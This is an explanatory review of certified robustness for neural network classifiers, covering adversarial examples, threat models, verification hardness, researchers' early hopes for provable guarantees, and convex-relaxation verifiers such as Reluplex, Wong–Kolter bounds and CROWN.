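# Certified robustness: what was hoped of provable guarantees for neural networks, and what they delivered

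## What a robustness certificate says

Certified robustness is a field of machine-learning research whose methods prove that a neural network's output cannot change when its input changes by less than a stated amount. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, computes a score for each possible class (such as "panda" or "school bus"), and outputs the class with the highest score. Each certificate covers one picture and one limit, and proves that no picture within that limit of the original gets a different class. Researchers wanted such proofs because ordinary networks lacked this stability, and most early attempts to repair them without proofs did not last.

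### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest alteration that would produce a wrong label. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found an alteration that a person could hardly see. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples.

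The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint, calculated pattern to the photograph, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. The pattern changed each value in the picture by about one grey level out of 255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) later used the panda to introduce the subject to outsiders.

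The attack by Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step. The attacker computes whether raising or lowering each value in the picture slightly would increase the network's error, then moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a weighted sum, the basic operation inside a network. If the input has n values and the weights have an average size of m, shifting every value by ε in its worst direction moves the sum by ε·m·n, which grows with n even if ε stays tiny. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, so a shift of one grey level (1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1) can move such a sum by about 590 times the average weight.

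Random noise does far less damage than calculated changes, because its effects on the network's output mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Calculated changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

### Threat models and norms

Nobody can defend a classifier against unlimited changes, since an attacker could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. A threat model therefore states what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label), knowledge and capabilities. They advise assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the whole design of the defence.

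For capabilities, most research uses a norm, a measure of the size of a change. Write x for the original picture, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the list of differences between them. Two norms dominate:

- ‖δ‖∞ = the largest single difference, maxᵢ |δᵢ|
- ‖δ‖₂ = the Euclidean length of the change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker alter every value at once, each by at most ε. An ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean size of the whole change, which the attacker can spread over the picture or concentrate in one place. The set of all permitted pictures is the ball of radius ε around x. For a picture with only two values, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. Both limits rest on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter the true label, and Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not keep to either limit.

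### The definition, and what a proof adds

Let F(x) be the class that the network assigns to x. A certificate of radius ε at x is a proof that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A certificate is hard to obtain because it must hold for every picture within the limit, and there are too many to test. For one 224 by 224 colour picture, an ℓ∞ limit of eight grey levels allows up to 17 settings for each of the 150,528 values, so the number of permitted pictures has about 185,000 digits.

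A proof bounds the worst case, so it can cover infinitely many pictures without checking each one. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes this as the optimisation problem of finding the point in the ball where the right class has its smallest lead over a rival class. If that smallest lead is above zero for every rival, the label cannot change within the ball. For a classifier that computes only weighted sums, this takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose "panda" leads "gibbon" by 2 points, and the weights that make up the difference between the two scores have absolute values that add up to 50. An ℓ∞ change of ε can cut the lead by at most 50ε, so no change smaller than 0.04 can switch the label from "panda" to "gibbon".

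Surviving attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. Carlini and colleagues observe that other researchers quickly showed that most proposed defences were wrong, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven of them. A defence can stop the known attacks without removing the underlying weakness. In a simple example from OpenAI, a developer has the classifier output only its top label, without scores. A tiny change to the picture then usually leaves the output unchanged, so an attack that uses the effects of small changes to guide its search stalls. But every picture that fooled the classifier before still fools it, and the attacker can find such pictures by training a substitute network and attacking that.

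Random testing is no better. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding such an input, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Researchers report three easily confused percentages for a classifier. Suppose a network labels nine of ten test images correctly. The strongest available attacks within a fixed radius succeed on two of those nine. A verifier, the program that searches for proofs, then finds a certificate at that radius for four of the remaining seven. As shares of all ten images, the three percentages are 90% labeled correctly, 70% also withstanding the attacks, and 40% certified.

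| Images | Label on the unaltered image | Attacks | Verifier | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | all fail | proof | clean, empirical robust and certified accuracy |
| 5–7 | right | all fail | no proof | clean and empirical robust accuracy |
| 8–9 | right | one succeeds | no proof | clean accuracy |
| 10 | wrong | not needed | proof | nothing |

Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy is 70% and certified accuracy is 40%. For the tenth image, the verifier has proved that the network gives the same wrong label throughout the ball. The image doesn't count toward certified accuracy, because a certificate shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

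The share of images on which the network is truly robust lies between 40% and 70%, with images 5 to 7 undecided. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, describes attacks as giving an upper bound on that share and certificates a lower bound. New attacks can only lower the upper bound, and better verifiers can only raise the lower one. For example, a network from March 2021 that led one of the ranking's tables scored 66.58% against the standard set of attacks, and 66.56% once its developers' own evaluation was also counted. *RobustBench* left certificates out of the ranking because the lower bounds are often far too low, especially for networks not trained for certification. A low certified accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network is fragile or the verifier is weak.

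### Soundness, completeness and the cost of exact answers

A verifier checks a network against a specification, which is a precise statement of the property to prove. University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) treats the network as a short program without loops, and the specification requires it to output "car" for every input in a stated range. The verifier is sound if it never "proves" a false specification. It is complete if it proves every true one, so that a failure to certify means that an adversarial example exists. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returned "not proved" would be sound and one that always returned "proved" would be complete. The second program would be much more dangerous because it would certify false specifications.

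A certificate must be sound, but in practice soundness comes with two qualifications. Some methods are sound only with high probability. Li and colleagues give the example of a verifier that rejects a non-robust input with 99.9% probability. Computers also round their arithmetic, and Li and colleagues report that two research groups exploited rounding errors to fool supposedly complete verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) is part of later work that checks networks in the rounded arithmetic that computers actually use.

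Complete verification takes a lot of computation because of the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the most common switching element in these networks. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without such elements, the network would be one large weighted sum, and verification would reduce to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. With them, each ReLU may be on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. A verifier that checks each combination separately may have to solve up to 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs, each an easy linear problem. A very small network with 300 ReLUs has up to about 10⁹⁰ cases.

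A cleverer method probably can't avoid the explosion in general. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed how to encode a hard logic puzzle in a network, so a fast verifier could also quickly solve the puzzle and thousands of other problems that no one has learned to solve quickly in decades of trying. Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether there is an input that violates the property. Whether the network is robust is the opposite question, which *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) classes as co-NP-complete, and that is no easier in practice.

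*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) later proved that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights either. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius on all networks.

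These theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify. Many ReLUs stay on, or stay off, throughout a small ball, so a verifier need not split them into cases. Still, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that difficult properties often remain infeasible to verify with a reasonable amount of computation. Incomplete verifiers are appealing because they run faster, though they fail to certify some robust inputs. They compute a cautious lower bound on the smallest lead and certify whenever that bound is above zero.

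### How large is a radius?

Papers quote radii such as 0.5 or 8/255 with little comment, on a scale where 0 is the darkest value and 1 the brightest. These radii are hard to compare across norms. An ℓ2 change of length ε, spread evenly over n values, moves each by ε/√n. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, √n is about 388, so a radius of 0.5 allows an even change of 0.0013 per value. That is a third of one grey level, too small for an 8-bit file to record. Within the same radius, an attacker could also change one value by half its range, or shift about 16,000 values, 11% of the picture, by one grey level each.

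| Limit, on a 224 by 224 colour picture | Even change to every value | Largest change to one value | Values that can all move by one grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 36/255 (about 0.14) | 0.0004, or 0.09 grey levels | 36 grey levels | 1,296 (0.9%) |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.0013, or 0.33 grey levels | half the range | 16,256 (11%) |
| ℓ2, 1 | 0.0026, or 0.66 grey levels | the whole range | 65,025 (43%) |
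| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.031, or 8 grey levels | 8 grey levels | all 150,528 |

For changes spread over a whole picture, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows 24 times as much as an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, even though 8/255 is the smaller number. An attacker who changes every value by eight grey levels produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 12. But the ℓ∞ limit rules out a single bright dot that the ℓ2 limit permits, so neither certificate implies the other.

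A change of one grey level to every value of a picture the size of the panda has an ℓ2 length of about 1.5. It lies well inside the ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 but outside all three ℓ2 balls in the table. Szegedy and colleagues changed photographs by an average of 0.0065 per value (as a root mean square), which is an ℓ2 length of about 2.5 at this size. They were aiming for one chosen wrong label, "ostrich", so smaller changes may well have been enough to cause some other error.

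Picture size matters as much as the norm. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, has colour pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5, spread evenly over those values, changes each by 2.3 grey levels, seven times as much as in the larger picture, and a radius of 36/255 changes each by 0.65. RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 or an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs.

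### Four families of methods

Convex relaxation replaces the bent line of each ReLU with a larger, straight-edged region, so that a solver can bound the worst case quickly. Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper limits for every neuron, layer by layer. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and derives a radius from the size of the majority. Lipschitz networks have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change, so the top class's lead determines a radius. Researchers often combine these methods with certified training, which makes the network's robustness easier to prove.

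## What researchers hoped for, 2016 to 2019

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers from several fields published their reasons for wanting proofs about neural networks, and nearly all of them attached conditions to their hopes. Some came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves hardware and software correct. Others studied attacks on machine learning, or worried that future AI systems might do irreversible damage the first time they failed.

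### Why a proof looked attractive

In June 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot explained in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* why testing cannot make a system secure. Testers run a system under various conditions and watch for defects. If they find n inputs that cause failures, they know that at least n exist, but defending the system requires knowing that at most n exist, which testing cannot establish. Goodfellow and Papernot quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." By verification, they meant a convincing case that the system would behave acceptably in a very wide variety of conditions.

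A model could withstand the single-step attack that fooled the panda classifier and still fall to a slower, more thorough attack. Defences of the time kept failing this way. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a post from the AI company DeepMind, reported that many models looked robust against weak attacks but had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

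The main rival to certification was adversarial training, in which developers search for the most harmful altered pictures during training and teach the network to label them correctly. It held up better than earlier defences, but *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (2018) points out that it offers no guarantee against a stronger attacker, such as one who tries permitted changes by brute force. A proof covers every attack within the threat model, including those nobody has invented yet. This strongly appealed to researchers who had seen one defence after another fail.

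In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." They did not think verification was urgent, because the models of the day broke so easily that testing was enough to expose their flaws. They hoped for better defences in the near future, and expected verification to become necessary once testing could no longer find the remaining weaknesses.

### The example of chips and software

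Researchers in formal methods could point to chip designers, who routinely used automated proofs, and to programmers, who used related techniques to find bugs and security holes. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, first published in July 2016 and revised in October 2017, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) asked what it would take to do the same for AI. They defined "Verified AI" as the goal of designing AI-based systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" against mathematically specified requirements.

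A conventional verifier needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. It outputs yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with an example of the failure. Seshia and colleagues argued that all three inputs are hard to write down for a system that learns. They described five challenges, with self-driving cars as the running example, and suggested a response to each.

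| Challenge | Why it is hard | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list every relevant variable in rush-hour traffic, and a model that allows any behaviour at all produces too many false alarms | Work out the assumptions under which the car is safe, and monitor them on the road |
| Writing the specification | No obvious formula defines the task of telling people from other objects | Specify the behaviour of the whole car |
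| Modelling a system that learns | A deep network is large and non-linear, and may change as new data arrive | Replace the network with a simpler mathematical abstraction |
| Computing the answer | Cars combine discrete and continuous behaviour, other drivers are unpredictable, and most verifiers only answer yes or no | Use randomised methods, and verifiers that return a number |
| Building systems that are correct from the start | No theory explained how to combine learned and conventional parts safely | Combine proofs made during design with checks and recovery while the system runs |

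Seshia and colleagues thought that a formal specification of an object recogniser might be impossible to write, and also unnecessary. They proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. They argued that it should be straightforward to require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object, a requirement that does not mention the neural network. A robustness certificate, by contrast, covers only the classifier and does not establish whether a wrong label would cause the car to hit anything.

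The paper also aimed for less than its title suggests. Seshia and colleagues believed that in many settings, including autonomous driving, it would be difficult, if not impossible, to build AI systems that are correct by construction. They argued that most of the verification problems involved are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, and that the environment is too hard to model. For such settings they recommended a fallback in which a complex, error-prone module hands control to a simpler, formally verified one.

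### DeepMind's three-part programme

By March 2019, DeepMind had a group called Robust and Verified Deep Learning. Kohli and three colleagues in the group set out its programme in a post on eliminating bugs. They defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, such as labelling a sloth as a race car after a tiny change to the picture, or making a prediction that violates the laws of physics. They wanted to find such bugs by testing, remove them by training, and prove their absence by formal verification.

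To test reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error guided by rewards, the group had built programs that searched for situations in which the agents fail. Within minutes, these programs found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. Some agents navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people on average, but still failed on surprisingly simple mazes.

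Researchers hoped to train networks to meet a specification by calculating an upper bound on how badly a network could violate it, then adjusting the network to lower that bound. The bound had to be quick to calculate because it was recalculated as the network changed. Kohli and colleagues offered interval bound propagation as evidence that this worked, since it had lowered the provable error rate on two standard sets of small images.

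The group treated formal verification as an optimisation problem, finding the worst violation of a specification. The verifier solves an easier "dual" problem, whose answer is always at least as bad as the worst violation. If that answer satisfies the specification, the property holds. The method is sound but incomplete, so it can fail to prove a property that does hold.

Pushmeet Kohli, who led the group, gave a less technical explanation in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, published in June 2019 as *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He observed that a room contains infinitely many points, but four walls, a floor and a ceiling enclose them all. A verifier can similarly describe a set of pictures compactly and follow that description through the network.

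Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledged that existing methods "do not easily scale to modern deep learning systems", which might contain hundreds of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). They hoped that AI could help with its own verification, so that the tools would improve along with the systems they checked. They also wanted public tools for engineers, specifications that covered more than small changes to pictures, and ways to learn a specification from human feedback when nobody could write it out in full.

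### Guarantees for much more capable systems

Paul Christiano, looking further ahead, worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In a February 2018 essay, he argued that good average performance would not be enough for powerful systems, because even a rare failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. He thought the difficulty of guaranteeing worst-case behaviour was one of the most likely reasons that alignment might prove impossible for systems built with existing machine-learning methods.

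Christiano was mainly concerned with systems using their intelligence to do something actively harmful. A classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon is merely incompetent, so image certificates were at most a first step towards what he wanted. He wrote as an outsider to the technical work and described three routes to worst-case guarantees: adversarial training, verification, and transparency (examining a network's internals to understand what it computes).

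Adversarial training may miss some failures. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The thirtieth would then take about 34 years to find, yet a deployed system might run into it at any time, because the real world is far more complex than the training environment. Verification would remove this worry, but he saw complexity and specification as problems with it.

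He was fairly hopeful that complexity would not make verification infeasible, because developers can train a model to be easy to verify and may need to prove only an undemanding property that the model satisfies by a wide margin. Certified training follows the first of these suggestions.

Specification looked at first sight like an unfixable problem, because a verifier needs an exact definition of the behaviour it must rule out. Christiano suggested three ways around this, and did not think that any of them was satisfactory on its own:

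- Train a model to imitate a trusted overseer who judges whether an output is catastrophic, and use that model as the specification. It can be very slow, because the finished system never has to run it. Verification would then transfer the reliability of a slow model to a fast one.
- Start with a simple process that people trust and build stronger overseers from it in stages, using verification at each stage to obtain a trusted model for the next.
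- Do without an explicit specification. The verifier would search a larger, artificial set of "attacks" that is easier to search than the set of real inputs, and a program that recognises catastrophes would have to be extended to judge these artificial cases too. Christiano conceded that the result would no longer be a certificate in the traditional sense.

He concluded that all three routes to worst-case guarantees felt very difficult, but that researchers had found no convincing reason why they could not work. He expected verification to yield partial solutions that developers would have to combine with other methods.

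Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was less hopeful. To him, specification looked like a deal-breaker because nobody can write down a good specification of what people want, which is a central difficulty of AI safety. He thought using one model as the specification for another might work in theory, but he expected it to take a lot of resources. Most verification methods require fast, unlimited access to the specification, but consulting an overseer is slow. Someone would also have to extend the overseer's judgements to every possible input.

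Christiano replied that a specification faster than the model would not help much anyway. In his proposal, the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, so verification should need somewhat more compute too. Shah accepted this, but suspected that a worst-case guarantee would need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the gap would widen in more complex environments. Christiano doubted that this was true in general. If the behaviour is hard to learn but the safety property is easy to satisfy, proving the property might add little to the total compute. Shah agreed that his argument did not always hold and so was not a clear obstruction.

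The exchange weakened the argument that verification takes too much computation, but specifications were still hard to write. Image certificates avoid that difficulty by using a property that is easy to state, that the label stays the same throughout a ball. A successful image certificate is therefore good evidence about Christiano's complexity problem but almost no evidence about his specification problem.

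### Known obstacles

Verification was still young in 2017, when Goodfellow and Papernot traced its history. The first system that could show that a network's label stayed constant around a picture dated from 2010, and its developers had demonstrated it only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. A later system worked on ImageNet classifiers but relied on assumptions, such as that only some neurons mattered for each picture. It could not give an absolute guarantee, because an attacker who manipulated an ignored neuron could escape detection. Reluplex, the exact method from 2017, handled much larger networks than the 2010 system by exploiting the simple structure of ReLUs.

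Goodfellow and Papernot also saw two limits that faster computers would not remove. A certificate covers the neighbourhood of one known picture, and nobody can list in advance every picture a deployed system will receive. They also called the neighbourhood "somewhat arbitrary". The full set of pictures that deserve the same label is presumably larger and irregular in shape, and nobody knows how to define it.

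Kohli thought deciding what to prove was harder than proving it. He told the podcast that "you can only verify what you can specify." Someone explaining to another person what a car is can rely on shared concepts. If the listener points at a child's four-wheeled scooter, the speaker can add that a car is bigger and that people sit inside it. A neural network learns from examples of inputs and outputs, which Kohli called a very poor form of teaching, and researchers did not know whether it had learned the same concepts. Seshia and colleagues, Shah, and Kohli worked on quite different problems, but all regarded specification as a serious obstacle.

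### How confident were they?

None of these writings contains a forecast of the certified accuracy that networks would reach on any image dataset by any date, or a numerical probability that verification would succeed.

Goodfellow and Papernot made the most confident statement. They wrote that a guarantee describing which inputs a model processes correctly was central to the future of machine learning in the presence of attackers, and predicted that it would "almost certainly be grounded in formal verification." In the same post, they considered the possibility that no verification system would ever exist, because no model would ever be both fully robust and accurate.

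That worry drew on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all classification methods perform equally well on new data when averaged over every possible dataset. The theorem does not directly apply to small input changes that don't change the true label, and Goodfellow and Papernot left open whether a similar limit exists for them. Attackers might have a permanent advantage if it does, but otherwise defenders might have the advantage on a broad set of problems, and algorithms with guarantees could follow.

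Kohli cited the history of software as a reason for optimism. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, but engineers built good tools that can do this for many real programs. He also credited decades of work on testing and verification with making operating systems crash less often than they did in the 1980s and 1990s. Neural networks might even be easier to analyse than ordinary software in one respect, because they combine many copies of a few simple operations.

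But when the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, asked how confident he was in DeepMind's methods, Kohli answered that a question with an obvious answer would not be a good one for DeepMind to work on. When Wiblin later wondered whether making machine learning reliable might take a decade or two of hard work, Kohli gave no timescale and said that people had to take the problem seriously and learn from history. Nearly six years after the DeepMind post, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) still described the lack of robustness as unresolved.

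### Four tests

These researchers gave no dates for their hopes, but the aims and conditions they stated suggest four tests for comparing those hopes with what the methods later achieved.

1. Do the methods work on networks of realistic size? DeepMind's post mentioned hundreds of millions of parameters in 2019, and the largest networks have grown a great deal since. A later talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, treats a model with a few billion parameters as very small, and as already far beyond what formal verification tools can usefully handle. Progress therefore has two yardsticks: the networks that researchers had in mind when they stated their hopes, and the networks in use today.

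2. Is the certified radius useful, at a tolerable loss of clean accuracy? Robustness alone is easy to achieve. A classifier that calls every picture a panda never changes its answer, so it is perfectly robust at any radius. On a test set with ten equally common classes, one of them pandas, its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy would both be 10%. A certified accuracy therefore means little without the radius, the network's clean accuracy, and the accuracy of an ordinary network on the same pictures.

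3. Does the specification cover harms that people care about? Small changes to pixel values were a convenient place to start, and Kohli and colleagues called them an excellent testbed. They had begun to explore specifications with direct relevance to the real world. Seshia and colleagues wanted guarantees about collisions, and Christiano wanted to exclude catastrophic behaviour. The more a certificate covers of what could actually go wrong with a system, the better it does on this test.

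4. Do developers use certificates in deployed systems? Automated proof earned its reputation in the chip industry, where engineers rely on it in their daily work. DeepMind's programme was also about deployment, and Kohli and colleagues wanted tools that would show engineers how a system might fail before it did widespread harm. A high score on a research benchmark would not meet that standard. A company that computed certificates for its product, and delayed or changed the product when they fell short, would.

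## Convex relaxations and the checking of finished networks, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, exact verifiers could check useful properties of networks with a few hundred neurons. By 2026, the best tools could do this for some networks with millions of parameters. Most of these tools still rely on convex relaxation. Researchers found the limits of relaxation within about two years, and later progress came from combining it with the case-by-case search it was meant to avoid.

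### Exact solvers

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, their exact verifier from 2017, on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and a prototype replaced the table with 45 networks totaling about three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

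Katz and colleagues specified ten properties for these networks. One is that a network must never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of such a property covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in a stated range, so it is much broader than a certificate that covers only inputs close to a single image.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure that adjusts variables one at a time until they satisfy a set of linear constraints. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and then repairs the violations one by one. It splits the problem into two cases, with a ReLU on in one and off in the other, only when that ReLU repeatedly needs repair. This avoids most of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases, but Reluplex was still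 slow. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) took another exact route in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Mixed-integer programming is linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, and commercial solvers for it have had decades of refinement. Suppose that a ReLU's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Four linear constraints and a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, describe its output y exactly:

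- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

The constraints force y = x when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A ReLU that stays on or stays off throughout the ball needs no switch, so the difficulty depends mainly on the number of "unstable" ReLUs, those that could be on or off. Tjeng and colleagues verified image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, though these classifiers had been trained with methods that leave few ReLUs unstable.

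They also computed the exact robustness of a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, which lets each pixel change by up to about 25 grey levels, 4.38% of the test images were either misclassified or had an adversarial example, and the solver proved the rest robust.

### The triangle

The whole-number switches make the problem hard. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. Eliminating a then leaves three constraints:

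- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l)

These constraints enclose a triangle on a graph of y against x, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides. The relaxation allows every point inside the triangle, including many that the network can never produce. Any property that holds for the whole triangle therefore holds for the network, but one that fails somewhere in the triangle may still hold for the network.

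A tiny network shows how much precision interval arithmetic can lose. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first neuron minus the second. The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between −1 and 1.

The triangle relaxation does better because it bounds each neuron's output in terms of x. With l = −1 and u = 1, that output lies between max(0, x) and (x + 1)/2. The gap is widest at x = 0, where it is 0.5. There the linear programme can set the first neuron to 0.5 and the second to 0, or the reverse, so it bounds the network's output between −0.5 and 0.5. The remaining error arises because the relaxation treats the neurons separately and does not require two neurons with the same input to have the same output.

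### Wong and Kolter's dual bound

Solving a linear programme for every image is too slow during training, when the network changes thousands of times. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter instead used the dual problem, in which every permitted solution gives a valid bound on the original. Since they didn't need the best dual solution, they used a formula to produce a good one, which takes about as much computation as the backward pass that ordinary training already performs.

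The formula replaces each unstable ReLU with multiplication by s = u/(u − l) plus an unknown error between 0 and −s·l. The replacement is valid because the ReLU's output always lies between s·x and s·x − s·l, two parallel lines that enclose the triangle. Applying it layer by layer, from the output back to the input, turns the whole network into one weighted sum of pixel values plus a limited total error, so the worst case is almost as easy to compute as for a network without ReLUs.

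In the two-neuron example, s is 0.5. The x/2 terms cancel, and the remaining two errors put the output between −0.5 and 0.5, the same bounds as the full linear programme. On larger networks, the shortcut usually gives looser bounds.

Wong and Kolter trained a network to make this bound small and obtained a certified error of 5.8% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. Certified error is 100% minus certified accuracy, and it is an upper limit on the error rate that any attack within the radius can cause. Tjeng and colleagues later calculated the same network's exact error rate under the worst possible attack, which was 4.38%. A strong attack had produced an error rate of 4.11% on this network, which is closer to the exact rate than the certified 5.8%.

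The method also needs the limits l and u for every hidden neuron, and the computation required to find them grows with the square of the number of neurons. In *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* (2018), Wong, Schmidt and colleagues estimated these limits with random projections, which made the computation grow only in proportion to the number of neurons. They also extended the method to residual networks, then the standard design for image classifiers, and chained several networks into a "cascade" in which each network handles the images that the earlier ones could not certify.

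| Method | Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues (semidefinite) | MNIST, 0.1 | 35% |
| Wong and Kolter (dual bound) | MNIST, 0.1 | 5.8% |
| Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (cascade) | MNIST, 0.1 | 3.1% |
| Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (cascade) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 36.4% |
| Wong, Schmidt and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% |

The results on the digits were good, and the result on CIFAR-10 at two grey levels was a large improvement on the previous best certified error of about 80%. But the network certified at eight grey levels mislabelled 71.3% of unaltered pictures, compared with 90% for random guessing among the ten classes. Training for certification had removed most of this network's usefulness.

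### Semidefinite and linear bounds

The semidefinite result in the table comes from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), in which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang studied networks with one hidden layer. They computed an upper bound on how fast one class's lead over another can change at any input, then multiplied it by the radius to bound the total change. Finding the exact maximum rate means choosing a setting for every hidden neuron and a direction for every pixel, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons and pixels.

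Raghunathan and colleagues represented each two-way choice as −1 or 1, then replaced each number with a vector of length 1, so that products of two numbers became dot products. The result is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. It captures interactions between pairs of choices, but it needs a matrix with a row and a column for every choice. Later in 2018 they extended semidefinite relaxation to deeper networks, though the size of the matrix remained an obstacle for large ones.

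Other methods used linear bounds, which gave up some precision for speed. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Like Wong and Kolter, they enclosed each neuron's activation function between two straight lines and substituted backwards from the output. CROWN's lines need not be parallel, and the method also works for curved activation functions.

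For a ReLU, any line y = αx with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit, and CROWN picks a slope of 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. In the two-neuron example, either choice gives output limits of −1 and 1, no better than intervals, while α = 0.5 tightens them to −0.5 and 0.5. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes all the slopes with the same kind of gradient calculation that trains networks. Researchers also combined CROWN with intervals to train networks, a method called CROWN-IBP.

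### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had many relaxed verifiers but no clear idea how much further these could improve. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) unified all the linear-programming verifiers they knew of. Some solved the relaxed problem directly and others solved its dual, but none could give a tighter bound than the optimum of that same problem. For a ReLU network, the relaxation encloses the graph of each unstable neuron's ReLU in a triangle.

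Salman and colleagues then computed the optimum to see how far the faster methods fell short of it. The size of each triangle depends on the limits of its neuron's input, so they needed the tightest limits for the hidden neurons as well as for the output. The experiments covered MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some trained ordinarily and some robustly, and took more than 22 CPU-years.

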